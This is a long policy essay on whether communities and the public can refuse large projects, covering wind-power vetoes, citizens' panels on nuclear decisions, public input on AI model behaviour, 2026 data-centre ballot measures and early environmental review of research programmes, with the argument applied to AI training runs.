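Wind power is popular in Sweden as a whole, yet municipalities stopped nearly every turbine they considered in 2025. This need not be irrational. Suppose a project is worth B to the country, a share s of that benefit reaches the host municipality, and its residents bear a cost C. If they also receive a payment m, a municipality that considers only its own interests will agree if

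sB + m > C

If B is 100, s is 1% and C is 10, the municipality refuses a project that would give the country ten times what it costs the residents. A payment of more than 9 would change its decision. If every municipality reasons this way, the country may get much less electricity than most of its people want. *Kommunala vetot* (Johnsson, Henryson and colleagues, 2023) makes this case against the veto, arguing that Sweden needs far more fossil-free power and that wind and solar are the cheapest and quickest sources to build.

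Supporters of the veto can reply that without it, the developer and the state have little reason to offer residents any compensation. The residents put up with the noise and the altered landscape, and they know best how much these matter. A country that gains ten times what they lose can afford to pay them. Norway's government seems to agree that municipalities should decide. Wien (2026) reports in *Lovfester kommunenes rett til å si ja eller nei til vindkraft* that the government plans to write into law municipalities' right to say yes or no to wind power.

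This reply works for noise and lost property value, but less well for losses that money cannot repair, such as a destroyed sacred site. It also depends on the municipality representing the people who are harmed. At Fosen, in Norway, wind farms were built on the winter pastures of Sami reindeer herders, a small minority in the area. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the licences violated the herders' right to their culture. The turbines kept running, and the herders eventually settled for compensation and other land. A municipal vote would not have protected them, because a local majority can harm a minority as easily as a national majority can.

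An early, binding answer from the municipality, combined with guaranteed payments, looks like the best compromise for wind farms. Developers would waste less money, and municipalities could still refuse. Indigenous peoples have a better case for a stronger right, because they have a prior claim to the land and often no realistic chance of winning a national vote.

### What each veto rests on

A community's power to refuse is only as secure as its legal basis.

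| Process | Legal basis | Who can override a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous consent | Self-determination and rights to traditional territory | The state, if it can justify this |
| Canada's duty to consult | The Crown's assumption of sovereignty over Indigenous land | The Crown, after consulting in good faith |
| Local votes on mines | A municipality's authority over local affairs | The owner of the minerals, usually the state or a province |
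| Swedish wind veto | Planning power under national law | The government in special cases, or parliament by changing the law |

In June 2026, Sweden's parliament removed a similar veto, which had let municipalities refuse uranium mining since 1977. The vote passed by the narrowest possible margin, according to *Kommunernas uranveto skrotas* (Holmberg, 2026). The government wanted uranium for its nuclear programme, and World Nuclear News' *Sweden's Parliament approves reclassification of uranium mining* (2026) reports that the new rules treat it much like other metals. A few days before the vote, the government announced an inquiry into giving municipalities more influence, short of a veto, over mining in alum shale, the rock that holds most of Sweden's uranium (Regeringen, *Utredning om stärkt kommunalt inflytande vid brytning i alunskiffer*, 2026).

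None of these legal bases fits a training run well, because a run needs no land or planning permission of its own. Canada's duty to consult begins when the Crown plans to act, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that Weyerhaeuser, a private company, did not owe the Haida this duty. A company that needs no permit to train a model would not trigger the duty. If a government began to license large runs, each licence would be an act of the state, and Indigenous peoples could at least argue that the government had to consult them.

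Self-determination could also cover projects that affect a people without standing on its land. The Saami Council, for instance, objected to a climate experiment planned in northern Sweden. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, requires consent when a project it finances uses Indigenous knowledge commercially. A people whose songs, medical knowledge or language recordings are in a model's training data could claim a similar right. That right would probably cover only that material, which the developer could leave out, and would not let the people stop the training run.

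## Citizens' panels, from reactors to AI models

Siting votes and Indigenous consent give power to people because of where they live or what land they hold. Organisers of a citizens' panel instead choose its members by lot to represent a whole population, so the panel can consider decisions that affect people far from any site. Governments have used panels to decide about nuclear reactors and nuclear waste. AI companies have borrowed parts of the method to ask the public how their models should behave.

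### How a panel works

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for choosing a citizens' panel. Organisers invite a random sample of roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people. From those who accept, they draw 30 to 200 members in a lottery with quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and income. Politicians and people with a professional interest in the subject can't serve.

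The members then hear from and question experts and interested parties on different sides. They discuss the evidence with a neutral facilitator, mostly in small groups because some people are reluctant to speak in front of a hundred others. At the end they vote or write a report, which often includes only the recommendations that more than 75% of them support. The conclusions are rarely binding, but some governments have to reply. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews the recommendations, and the government gives reasons if it rejects any.

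Choosing panel members by lot reduces the bias of ordinary hearings, which attract older people and homeowners, but some bias can remain because people can decline the invitation. If the panel votes, a narrow result in a small panel is weak evidence of what the whole population would have decided. For a simple random sample of n people who split evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 98/√n percentage points, or 14 points for a panel of 50.

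The deliberative poll, a type of panel developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys its members before and after they deliberate. *The Effects of Public Participation*, from the National Academies, reviews his experiments, some of which included control groups. Participants learned facts about the issue, and those who learned the most changed their opinions the most. Their social status did not affect whether they changed their minds. But after discussion, groups were as likely to become more polarised as less.

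### Shin-Kori 5 and 6

South Korea used a deliberative poll in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors near Ulsan. Moon Jae-in had just become president after promising to scrap the project and phase out nuclear power. He suspended construction, but the reactors were already almost 30% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). After an outcry over the wasted money and lost jobs, Moon handed the question to a citizens' panel. He said his administration would follow the result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

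According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, a government-appointed commission surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part. It drew 500 of them by lot, with quotas for gender, age and opinion of the reactors, so that the panel would not favour either side at the outset.

The members had a month to prepare. They received a 70-page book in which the commission explained the background and each side made its own case. The two cases appeared in reverse order in half the copies. A panel of nuclear experts checked the numbers but not the arguments. Members could also watch 11 online lectures and question experts from both sides.

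In October, 471 members met for three days. They held four sessions, on general reasons, safety and the environment, the economy, and the final choice. In each session they heard both sides, then talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten. Each group then sent one question to each side.

In the final survey, 59.5% of members wanted to resume construction and 40.5% wanted to abandon it, a gap far larger than the commission's margin of error of 3.5 points. But 53.2% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, and only 9.7% wanted to expand it. Moon accepted both conclusions. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes him as saying that construction would resume "in accordance with the outcome of the debate". The government would not build any further reactors.

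This is strong evidence that the panel influenced Moon, because he did the opposite of what he had promised voters. He could hardly have known the result in advance, and he would have found a vote to abandon the reactors just as hard to ignore. This holds even if, as a sceptic might argue, he wanted a way out of an expensive pledge and the panel let him retreat without admitting a mistake.

Many participants complained that they had too little time to talk. An hour shared among ten people gives each person six minutes, and the groups spent part of that hour agreeing on their question. Some commentators thought the three-month suspension itself put pressure on members to vote against the reactors. The suspension also cost about 100 billion won, and opposition parties demanded an apology for it.

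The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) raises a more serious objection, that the process gave little consideration to residents around the plant, whose fears had grown after an earthquake less than 50 kilometres away. This follows from the method, because Ulsan has about 2% of South Korea's population and a proportional panel of 471 would include about ten people from the whole city. A national panel can represent everyone a decision affects, but it gives those most exposed no more weight than anyone else.

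The decision to finish the reactors stood. Kim reports in *Shinori Units 5 and 6 Citizen Observation Group Inauguration Ceremony* that the plant's operator has since let groups of ordinary citizens observe the construction and propose changes. But Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in 2022, went against the broader recommendation by dropping the phase-out and reviving plans for new reactors.

Deliberation does not always lead participants to favour building. Matsui (2020) compares Shin-Kori with a deliberative poll the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in that poll.

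### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

In May 2016 a royal commission advised South Australia to pursue a facility to store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. It estimated that the state could earn $100 billion more than it spent. The premier, Jay Weatherill, responded with the largest consultation in the state's history, which began and ended with a citizens' jury.

The first jury, of 52 people, chose the issues for the whole state to discuss. The government then sent staff to 120 places, including 31 Aboriginal communities. The second jury had 328 members according to Carson's *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (2017), or 350 according to Law Society Journal's *Reclaiming the normative power of law* (2025). Its task was to say under what circumstances, "if any", the state could take the waste. The jurors met for six days over three weekends and heard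 more than 100 witnesses. In November, two-thirds of them concluded that the state should not take the waste under any circumstances, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*.

Weatherill answered in parliament nine days later (Parliament of South Australia, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*, 2016). He acknowledged that the jurors distrusted both the economic forecasts and the government's ability to run such a facility. But he contrasted their verdict with a survey of 4,000 residents, in which 43% supported pursuing the facility and 37% opposed it. He argued that only a referendum could settle the matter. If voters approved, the Aboriginal community at any chosen site would still have a final veto. The government would not change the law in the meantime.

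The referendum never took place. The opposition Liberal Party withdrew its support within days of the jury's report, and in June 2017 Weatherill told InDaily that the plan was "dead" because it could not work without the support of both main parties (*There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*).

The jury probably helped stop the plan, but the evidence is weaker than at Shin-Kori. Weatherill blamed the Liberals, and their timing suggests the verdict gave them a reason, or at least a good opportunity, to pull out. With an election due in 2018, they might have done so anyway.

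It is also unclear why the jurors were so much more hostile than the people surveyed. They had heard far more evidence, which may have changed their minds. But Carson, the research director of the foundation that oversaw the jury, describes serious flaws in the process. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to signal that they would vote no, and the organisers recorded about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. The government agency had handed out material that seemed to promote the facility, so many jurors arrived suspicious. On the first day, speakers mostly explained how the royal commission had worked instead of what the state would build. The agency had six months for a consultation that Carson thinks needed two years. Some jurors may therefore have been objecting to the process as much as to the facility.

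Carson still regards the verdict as proof that a jury is not a rubber stamp. The evidence supports her on this point, because the government that commissioned the jury clearly hoped for a different answer.

The jury also gave a minority more influence than its numbers would suggest. Carson believes only four of the 328 members were Indigenous, but the other jurors gave great weight to the objections of Aboriginal witnesses, which drew on a painful history with the nuclear industry. In a referendum, most voters would never have met those witnesses.

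### Which formats did better in 239 American cases

*Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) reports the largest comparison of participation formats. Beierle and Cayford screened more than 1,800 published case studies and kept 239 about environmental decisions in the United States. Researchers read each one and scored more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high. To test consistency, pairs of researchers scored about a tenth of the cases separately and had to agree at least two-thirds of the time.

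A case counted as successful if it met five goals: putting public values into the decision, improving the decision's quality, resolving conflict, building trust in institutions and informing participants. Participation did best at informing participants, scoring high in 77% of the cases with enough data, and worst at building trust, scoring high in 45%.

About half the cases were negotiations, mediations or other small groups that tried to reach agreement. The rest were mostly hearings, meetings, workshops and advisory committees that did not seek consensus. The groups that sought agreement did better on all five goals. The National Academies cite a combined measure from the same research, by which over 90% of negotiations and mediations were highly successful, compared with less than a quarter of public meetings and hearings.

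These scores describe success among the participants, who in the negotiations were typically professionals speaking for organised groups. Agreement is also easier when difficult people or subjects are absent, as they were in 36% of the 73 cases in which such groups resolved a conflict. The US Environmental Protection Agency, businesses and campaigners agreed on rules for cleaner petrol in one negotiation. Drivers in Milwaukee, who would have to pay for the petrol and had not taken part, were furious.

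None of these formats chose its members by lot, so the study is only indirect evidence about citizens' panels. It suggests that intensive discussion achieves more than a hearing does, and a lottery would address the narrow membership. But some negotiations were effective because negotiators could commit their organisations to a deal. A panel cannot do this, because its randomly chosen members don't represent organisations and have nothing to trade.

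The format may matter less than how the sponsor behaves. In *Democracy in Practice*, their book on the same cases, Beierle and Cayford identify the agency's responsiveness and the participants' motivation as major factors in success. Published case studies tend to favour successes, and Beierle and Cayford found some of this bias in their sample, though not enough to change their main conclusions.

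### Public input on AI models

AI companies have collected public views on their models' behaviour several times since 2023. The table compares three of these exercises with an academic project that also used public input to train a model.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they judged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | Principles for an AI system's behaviour | A test model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and was about equally capable |
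| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should advise and interact with people | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in various countries | Possible answers to sensitive prompts | OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave |
| *The urban right to AI*, 2026 | 30 community organisations in Montréal | Pairs of images of public spaces | In 2,100 later judgments, residents preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times |

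Anthropic's exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, offers the clearest evidence of public influence. Participants proposed short statements online and voted on each other's. The organisers turned those with broad support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. Infrastructure cases usually lack such a comparison, because nobody can build the same dam both with and without the public's comments. The test model was for research, but Anthropic later used a principle on disability rights from the exercise in training its Claude 3 models.

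OpenAI asked people to rank several answers to the same prompt and explain their choices, then compared the rankings with its Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or declined others, much as an agency replies to public comments. The effect on a finished model's behaviour is harder to trace because OpenAI did not publish a comparison like Anthropic's.

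Only Meta's exercise was a deliberative poll. In the other two, people voted or ranked answers without hearing witnesses or discussing the subject face to face. This method is adequate for finding out what people already prefer, but it would be much less adequate for a question most people know little about, such as whether a more capable model would be worth its risks.

The organisers of all four exercises asked for views on how a model should behave, not on whether to train it, how large to make it or when to begin. Developers mostly shape behaviour in post-training, after they have committed to building the model. A participant who thought the model should not exist could therefore only help decide how it would answer questions.

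Kyi and colleagues imagine a panel with more power. In their fictional example, a start-up wants to buy images that people uploaded to several online platforms and use them to train an image generator. The national data protection authority convenes an assembly that includes people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in other people's photographs. It also convenes a separate assembly of women and racialised people. Members question the companies and independent experts, and can accept the plan, accept it with conditions or reject it. They reject it because users had agreed to share their data before they could have known about this use. To try again later with newer images, the companies must go to another assembly.

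The story shows that a training plan can be turned into a question with a clear answer, though it is not evidence of how a real panel would vote. However, the fictional assembly can refuse only the images, so the start-up could still train its model on something else.

### Whether the sponsor has to listen

Whoever pays for a panel usually writes the question and decides what to do with the answer. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public agencies routinely absorb participation in AI projects without changing course. They studied 22 documents about a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and rules on surveillance technology in Oakland, California. Agencies recorded participation in forms they could count and audit, such as attendance figures and coded comments. A demand not to use the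 system at all fits none of these forms, so it tends to disappear from the record.

Detroit held a fully documented public process that changed nothing. Oakland did somewhat better because an ordinance gave the public a formal role in approving surveillance technology, but the ordinance's own organisers saw its exception for urgent circumstances as a way for the authorities to avoid that process. Pandey and Saxena chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. The South Australian jury is a counterexample, because its question allowed for a refusal and its answer was clear.

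Experimental evidence also suggests that sponsors can benefit from public participation whatever its effect on their plans. The National Academies describe a survey of 378 people about NASA's use of a nuclear generator in space. Everyone received the same information about the risks and benefits. Some then read that experts had planned the mission, while others read that experts and the public had contributed equally. The second group was significantly more supportive, even though both groups ranked the risks similarly. A company that publicises a consultation could gain similar goodwill without changing its plans.

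The best reply to this criticism is that a sponsor can promise to follow a panel's recommendation before knowing what it will be. Moon did so, and breaking that public promise would have been very damaging. Weatherill made the jury central to the consultation but did not promise to obey it, so he was free to propose a referendum instead. Such a promise is easiest to keep, and to check, when the question is as narrow as whether to finish two reactors. It would be much harder to keep for a long list of proposals like the Berlin climate assembly's.

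Promising in advance to follow a panel's decision also creates problems. Voters cannot remove 471 people chosen by lot, as they can a president, which is a good reason to hesitate before letting a panel make a final decision. A sponsor that has promised to obey also has more reason to influence the question and the evidence, so someone independent should control both. And a political promise binds only the person who makes it, as Yoon showed when he reversed the phase-out.

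A company could promise to follow a panel's verdict on a training run, but the public could not vote the company out for breaking its word. The promise would need to be in a contract or law that someone outside the company could enforce. It would also have to allow the panel to reject the run.

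## Data centres, where residents already decide something about AI

Every frontier model needs a data centre, and the people who live near a proposed one can often refuse it, as many did in 2026. By contrast, nobody can compel an AI company to follow a citizens' panel's verdict on a training run. How much refusing a data centre affects training depends on what local powers cover and whether the developer can build elsewhere.

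### Who can refuse a data centre

A large data centre in the United States needs approvals from several bodies, each responsible for a different part of the project.

| Power | Who usually holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | Whether a data centre may stand on the land |
| Electricity supply | The utility, under state regulators | Connection to the grid, new lines and who pays for them |
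| Air and water permits | State or local environmental agency | Generators, turbines, water use and waste water |
| Tax breaks and bonds | City, county or state | How much public support the project receives |
| Initiative or referendum | Voters, where the law allows it | A new local rule, or a decision the council has made |

Zoning is usually the strongest of these powers. Developers often want to build on farmland, which a council must first rezone, so the council can stop a project by declining to do so. It can also change its rules to exclude data centres, as San Marcos, Texas, did out of concern for its water and energy supplies. A state senator promised to contest the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Texas cities get their zoning power from the state, which could take it back.

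On 7 April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for any tax increment financing scheme above $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Under such a scheme, a city pays for a development's roads and pipes and recovers the cost from the extra property tax the development brings in. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes the measure as the first of its kind. This power over public money does not constrain a developer that can do without the subsidy.

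The threat of a vote is sometimes enough to discourage construction. MultiState, a government relations firm, reports that a proposed ban on data centres had this effect in Monterey Park, California.

Permits protect residents only if authorities enforce them before the machines start. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a supercomputer with gas turbines. The county issued an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the site began operating, and by then xAI had trained and released its Grok 3 model. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of today's opposition to the Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged the site's pollution and the lack of public oversight.

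### What voters decided in 2026

Voters had decided 47 measures by 13 November, 41 of them on 3 November in ten states. The side favouring data centres won only one of those 41, in Harwood, North Dakota. Bonatesta lists the other 40 results by type.

| Result on 3 November | Number |
|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 |
| Partial ban, in some cases only on large data centres | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium (a temporary ban), all in Maine | 3 |
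| Refusal to rezone land or add data centres to its permitted uses | 5 |
| New zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers that want tax incentives | 1 |
| Rejection of outline terms for a project | 1 |
| Non-binding vote against data centres | 9 |

Voters in the village of Ashville, Ohio, rejected the outline terms for a data centre project before the village and the company, EdgeConneX, had finished negotiating. The terms were meant to guide those negotiations.

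Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped local leaders in many of the state's towns draft the wording.

Several measures did less than the headlines suggested. Nine had no legal force, and the moratoria in Maine will soon expire. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus on the site of a former General Motors plant (Ballotpedia, 2026). Voters gave themselves the right to decide on any project on the site costing more than $450 million, but did not reject the campus itself.

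The near-unanimous results also exaggerate how often American towns oppose data centres. Citizens started more than half of the measures, and a town content with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. Even so, in a UMass Amherst poll cited by Whalen, only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their own community.

Clarksville, Arkansas, was the first town to vote in December, and it approved both bond measures, bringing the total to 46 restrictive results out of 49. Platt reports that construction there had begun earlier in the year. Harwood's data centre was also under construction when its residents voted. People may see less point in objecting once a project is going ahead, and more in collecting its taxes, though two towns are not much evidence. According to McCauley, two votes remain this year. Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December,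 and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote a week later on banning data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more.

Voters gave mostly local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names energy bills, land use and local control. Whalen notes that local and national activists have also raised concerns about pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Mahoney also describes an older demand among Black environmental activists for a real say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighbourhoods.

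It is harder to tell how many people were voting against AI itself. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that concern about data centres probably changed few votes for candidates.

### Harwood, from secret talks to a vote

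Harwood has about 940 residents and is ten miles from Fargo. In July 2025, both mayors signed non-disclosure agreements with Applied Digital, a Texas company that wanted to build a data centre. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, describes what happened next, mostly from the point of view of Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the opposition.

According to Swartz, residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began in September. That month the council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry. The data centre covers 160 acres and might eventually expand to 900. Swartz worried about noise because a school is within about a mile of the site. He says the council did not let him speak at a meeting.

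He and other residents formed a group called Voices of Harwood. By January 2026 they had drafted the charter amendment on notice and hearings, which would also have required an independent technical review. They chose a charter amendment because they considered it stronger than an ordinance. But it would have applied only to future projects, so it could not have stopped Applied Digital. Greenwood reports that about 76% of voters rejected it, and that the mayor, who had opposed it, warned against treating the result as a simple verdict on data centres.

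Applied Digital denies that it leaves residents out. Nick Phillips, one of its executives, told Rogelberg that the company holds town halls, public forums and one-to-one meetings that go "well above and beyond" the legal requirements. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can hold many meetings in three weeks and residents who first hear of a project that late would still have hardly any time to find an independent adviser or organise a petition.

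Developers usually say confidentiality stops landowners from raising their prices and competitors from learning their plans. These are reasonable concerns until the company has secured a site. It could buy an option on the land, which fixes the price, and then announce the project before the council votes on rezoning. In Harwood, the confidentiality agreements were in force during the weeks when early notice would have helped residents most, and the opposition had no traceable influence on the project.

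The developer's name also reveals little about what the computers will do. The user of the Harwood site is Oracle, which rents computing power to other companies. In Clarksville, the ordinances on the ballot authorised leases to Hatchbo LLC and SF ARK1 LLC, and voters could not have told from those names whether anyone would train a model there.

### The case for faster permits

Anthropic set out the developers' case in *Build AI in America* (2025). It forecast that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, and that a single frontier training run would use a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027, while one in 2028 would use a 5-gigawatt data centre. Construction takes up to two years and most approvals must come first, so a site opening in 2028 needed most of its permits by 2026.

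Anthropic argues that the United States approves AI infrastructure too slowly. Zoning and federal environmental reviews can each take years, and connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years. Chinese authorities usually issue construction permits within three to six months. Anthropic attributes this speed partly to laxer standards and does not recommend copying China's approach, but it warns that delays could push AI infrastructure out of the United States.

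One of its proposals is to let companies build on land owned by the Department of Defense or Department of Energy. State and local zoning would not apply there, so neighbours would no longer have a local council that could refuse the project. The project would instead go through a federal review under NEPA, which only requires the agency to study it.

Anthropic also wants developers, rather than households, to pay for new power lines. That would address one of the most common objections to data centres, but it would not give residents any more say.

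Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) describes a 2025 executive order to speed up federal permits and a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would loosen federal rules for data centres with their own power supply. Neither overrides local zoning, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996 does so for mobile phone masts. It forbids towns to refuse a mast because of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. A similar law for data centres could let councils consider noise and traffic but not what the computers are for.

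New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July, and *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared other states would follow. President Trump condemned the moratorium (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). In August, he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". But according to Reason, developers can expect little help from state governments, because a growing number of governors are restricting data centres themselves. The House of Representatives has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity (News From The States, 2026, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*).

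### What a local permit leaves out

Grove City, Janesville and Mandan set their thresholds in acres, megawatts, gallons and dollars. A data centre that exceeds them needs approval, regardless of which models it trains or whether it only stores photographs.

A town would struggle to write a rule about training even if it wanted one. Operators can use many of the same chips to train a model one week and answer users' questions the next, and a new tenant can move in without changing the building. An inspector can measure noise at the fence but would need the company's records to find out what the chips were computing.

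Most objections concern local effects, so developers can often meet them without changing anything about the training. A company that pays for its power lines, uses less water and installs quieter fans has dealt with much of what residents complained about. Residents gain real influence over the data centre this way, but not over the model trained there.

### Whether refusals delay computing or only move it

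A developer that needs one site fails only if every suitable place refuses. If there are k candidates and each refuses independently with probability q, the chance that they all refuse is

qᵏ

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year. If each of a developer's five candidate sites independently has a 50% chance of being blocked, the developer ends up without a site only about 3% of the time. The developer needs just one community to accept, whereas in Cumbria a single refusal stopped the search for a nuclear waste site.

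Towns do not decide independently, though. Campaigns spread from one town to the next, as they did in Ohio, and a statewide moratorium rules out every site in the state at once. Very large sites are also scarce, so the few places that could supply several gigawatts have more bargaining power than an ordinary town.

A developer can sometimes get around a refusal. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site, which lay outside the city in Pima County, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. State regulators approved its electricity contract that December. The refusal probably saved a good deal of water in a desert city, but it did not limit what the computers could be used for.

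Refusals have cost developers a lot of money across the country. Heatmap counts at least $260 billion of investment cancelled in 2026 after sustained local opposition, half of it between July and September. Other trackers use different definitions and get lower figures. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites the firm Relae's count of 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion in the same three months, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but it included delays as well as cancellations (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

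Heatmap compares its total with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI this year. The total is about a third of that spending, but this ratio doesn't measure the share of new computing power the country lost, because developers would have spread the cancelled investment over several years and some will build the same capacity elsewhere. Heatmap thinks the total itself is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

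A rough calculation gives an idea of what such losses could mean for training. Suppose the industry's computing capacity doubles every T months, and refusals remove a share f of what it would otherwise have had. The industry then reaches any given level of capacity later, by

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

If data-centre capacity doubles every 12 months and refusals remove 20% of it, reaching a given capacity takes about four months longer. At that growth rate, even a large loss of capacity causes a fairly short delay. The doubling time and the 20% are both assumptions, and the true share is probably smaller because some refused projects move elsewhere.

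Companies can also protect training from a shortage by serving fewer users or charging them more. But training is harder to fit into leftover space. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that companies trained the largest models mostly within single data centres, while they could run finished models at many smaller sites. A training site does not have to be near the model's users, though, so a company can look for remote places with plenty of power. Companies can also split training across sites, as Google did in 2023 when it used chips in several data centres to train its first Gemini Ultra model.

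MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that restrictions could have substantial effects on AI capacity. That is plausible if many more states follow New York. Votes in scattered towns are more likely to cause modest delays and cost increases, and to change where training happens. These votes give residents no say over a model's size, data or safety tests. If a refusal leaves a company short of computing power, the company still decides which of its models to delay.

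## When the public was given a say over research

Training a model is more like running an experiment than building a data centre, because nobody knows the result in advance and most of the effects come later, when people use the model. Since the 1970s, people have demanded a say over other research of this kind, including a new type of nuclear reactor, gene splicing and attempts to cool the climate. They have had the most success where the research needed public money or a permit, took place at a named site and began with a small step.

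### Review before the money is spent

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of US nuclear power, made the fast breeder reactor a priority. A breeder turns common uranium-238 into plutonium fuel. After about ten years, it should have made enough plutonium to refuel itself and supply a second reactor. The AEC predicted that by 2000, breeders would have as much generating capacity as all the country's power stations had in the early 1970s.

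The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) accepted that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a non-profit, sued for a statement on the whole programme. The AEC replied that this would require it "to look into the crystal ball". In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972), the first judge to hear the case, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, sided with the agency and ruled that no statement was due until the AEC built a demonstration plant.

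The D.C. Circuit reversed this decision in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). It held that NEPA covers major federal research programmes if the resulting technology would significantly affect the environment. The harder question was when the agency should write its impact statement. If it writes too early, it can only guess, and the judges did not want statements modelled on the fiction of Jules Verne or H. G. Wells. If it waits until the technology works, the statement will be accurate but of little use, because by then the agency will have spent the money and given up the alternatives.

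The judges proposed four questions for finding the right moment:

- How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
- How much useful information already exists about its effects and about the alternatives?
- How far is the programme committing resources for good and ruling out other options?
- How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

For the breeder, every answer favoured an immediate review. The government was spending more than $100 million a year and expected to spend a total of over $2 billion. The AEC admitted that this spending had slowed work on other technologies. It also expected the programme to produce about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000. It had already published a cost-benefit analysis with forecasts beyond 2000 and used it to persuade Congress to fund the programme. The judges concluded that if the AEC could make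 forecasts reliable enough for Congress, it could also forecast environmental effects well enough for an impact statement.

The court's main worry was that investment in a technology "acts to compel" its use. This can happen even if everyone behaves rationally. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit B and cause harm H, and developing it costs C in total. Once the developer has spent a share s of that cost, it is worth continuing if

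B − H > (1 − s)C

If B is 100, H is 50 and C is 80, the programme is not worth starting, because its net benefit of 50 is less than its cost of 80. Once half the money has been spent, finishing costs only another 40, so the programme passes the same test even though the harm is as large as before. A review at that point could honestly recommend continuing a programme that an earlier review would have rejected.

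This argument applies to AI training because a company commits chips, staff and data to a run before anyone can test the model. By the time tests reveal its abilities, the company has paid for it and would lose money by withholding it. A review before release can change the terms of release but comes too late to influence the decision to train. The judges' reply to the crystal-ball objection is also relevant, because a company that can forecast a model's abilities well enough to raise money from investors could presumably give the public a forecast too. That forecast would be less reliable than the AEC's waste estimates, though, because a model's effects depend heavily on what people do with it.

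The ruling had less effect on the breeder itself. The plaintiffs had not asked the court to stop the programme, so the judges only declared that an impact statement was due. The AEC's successor completed one in 1975. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983, mainly because of its rising cost, and there is little sign that the statement caused this.

The ruling's legal force has also weakened. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) called it a landmark that extended NEPA to the earliest stages of a programme. Three years later, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, the Supreme Court said that judges could not use such a balancing test to demand an impact statement before an agency had formally proposed anything. The argument about timing is still good, but a legislature would probably have to write it into law.

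### Public money and private research

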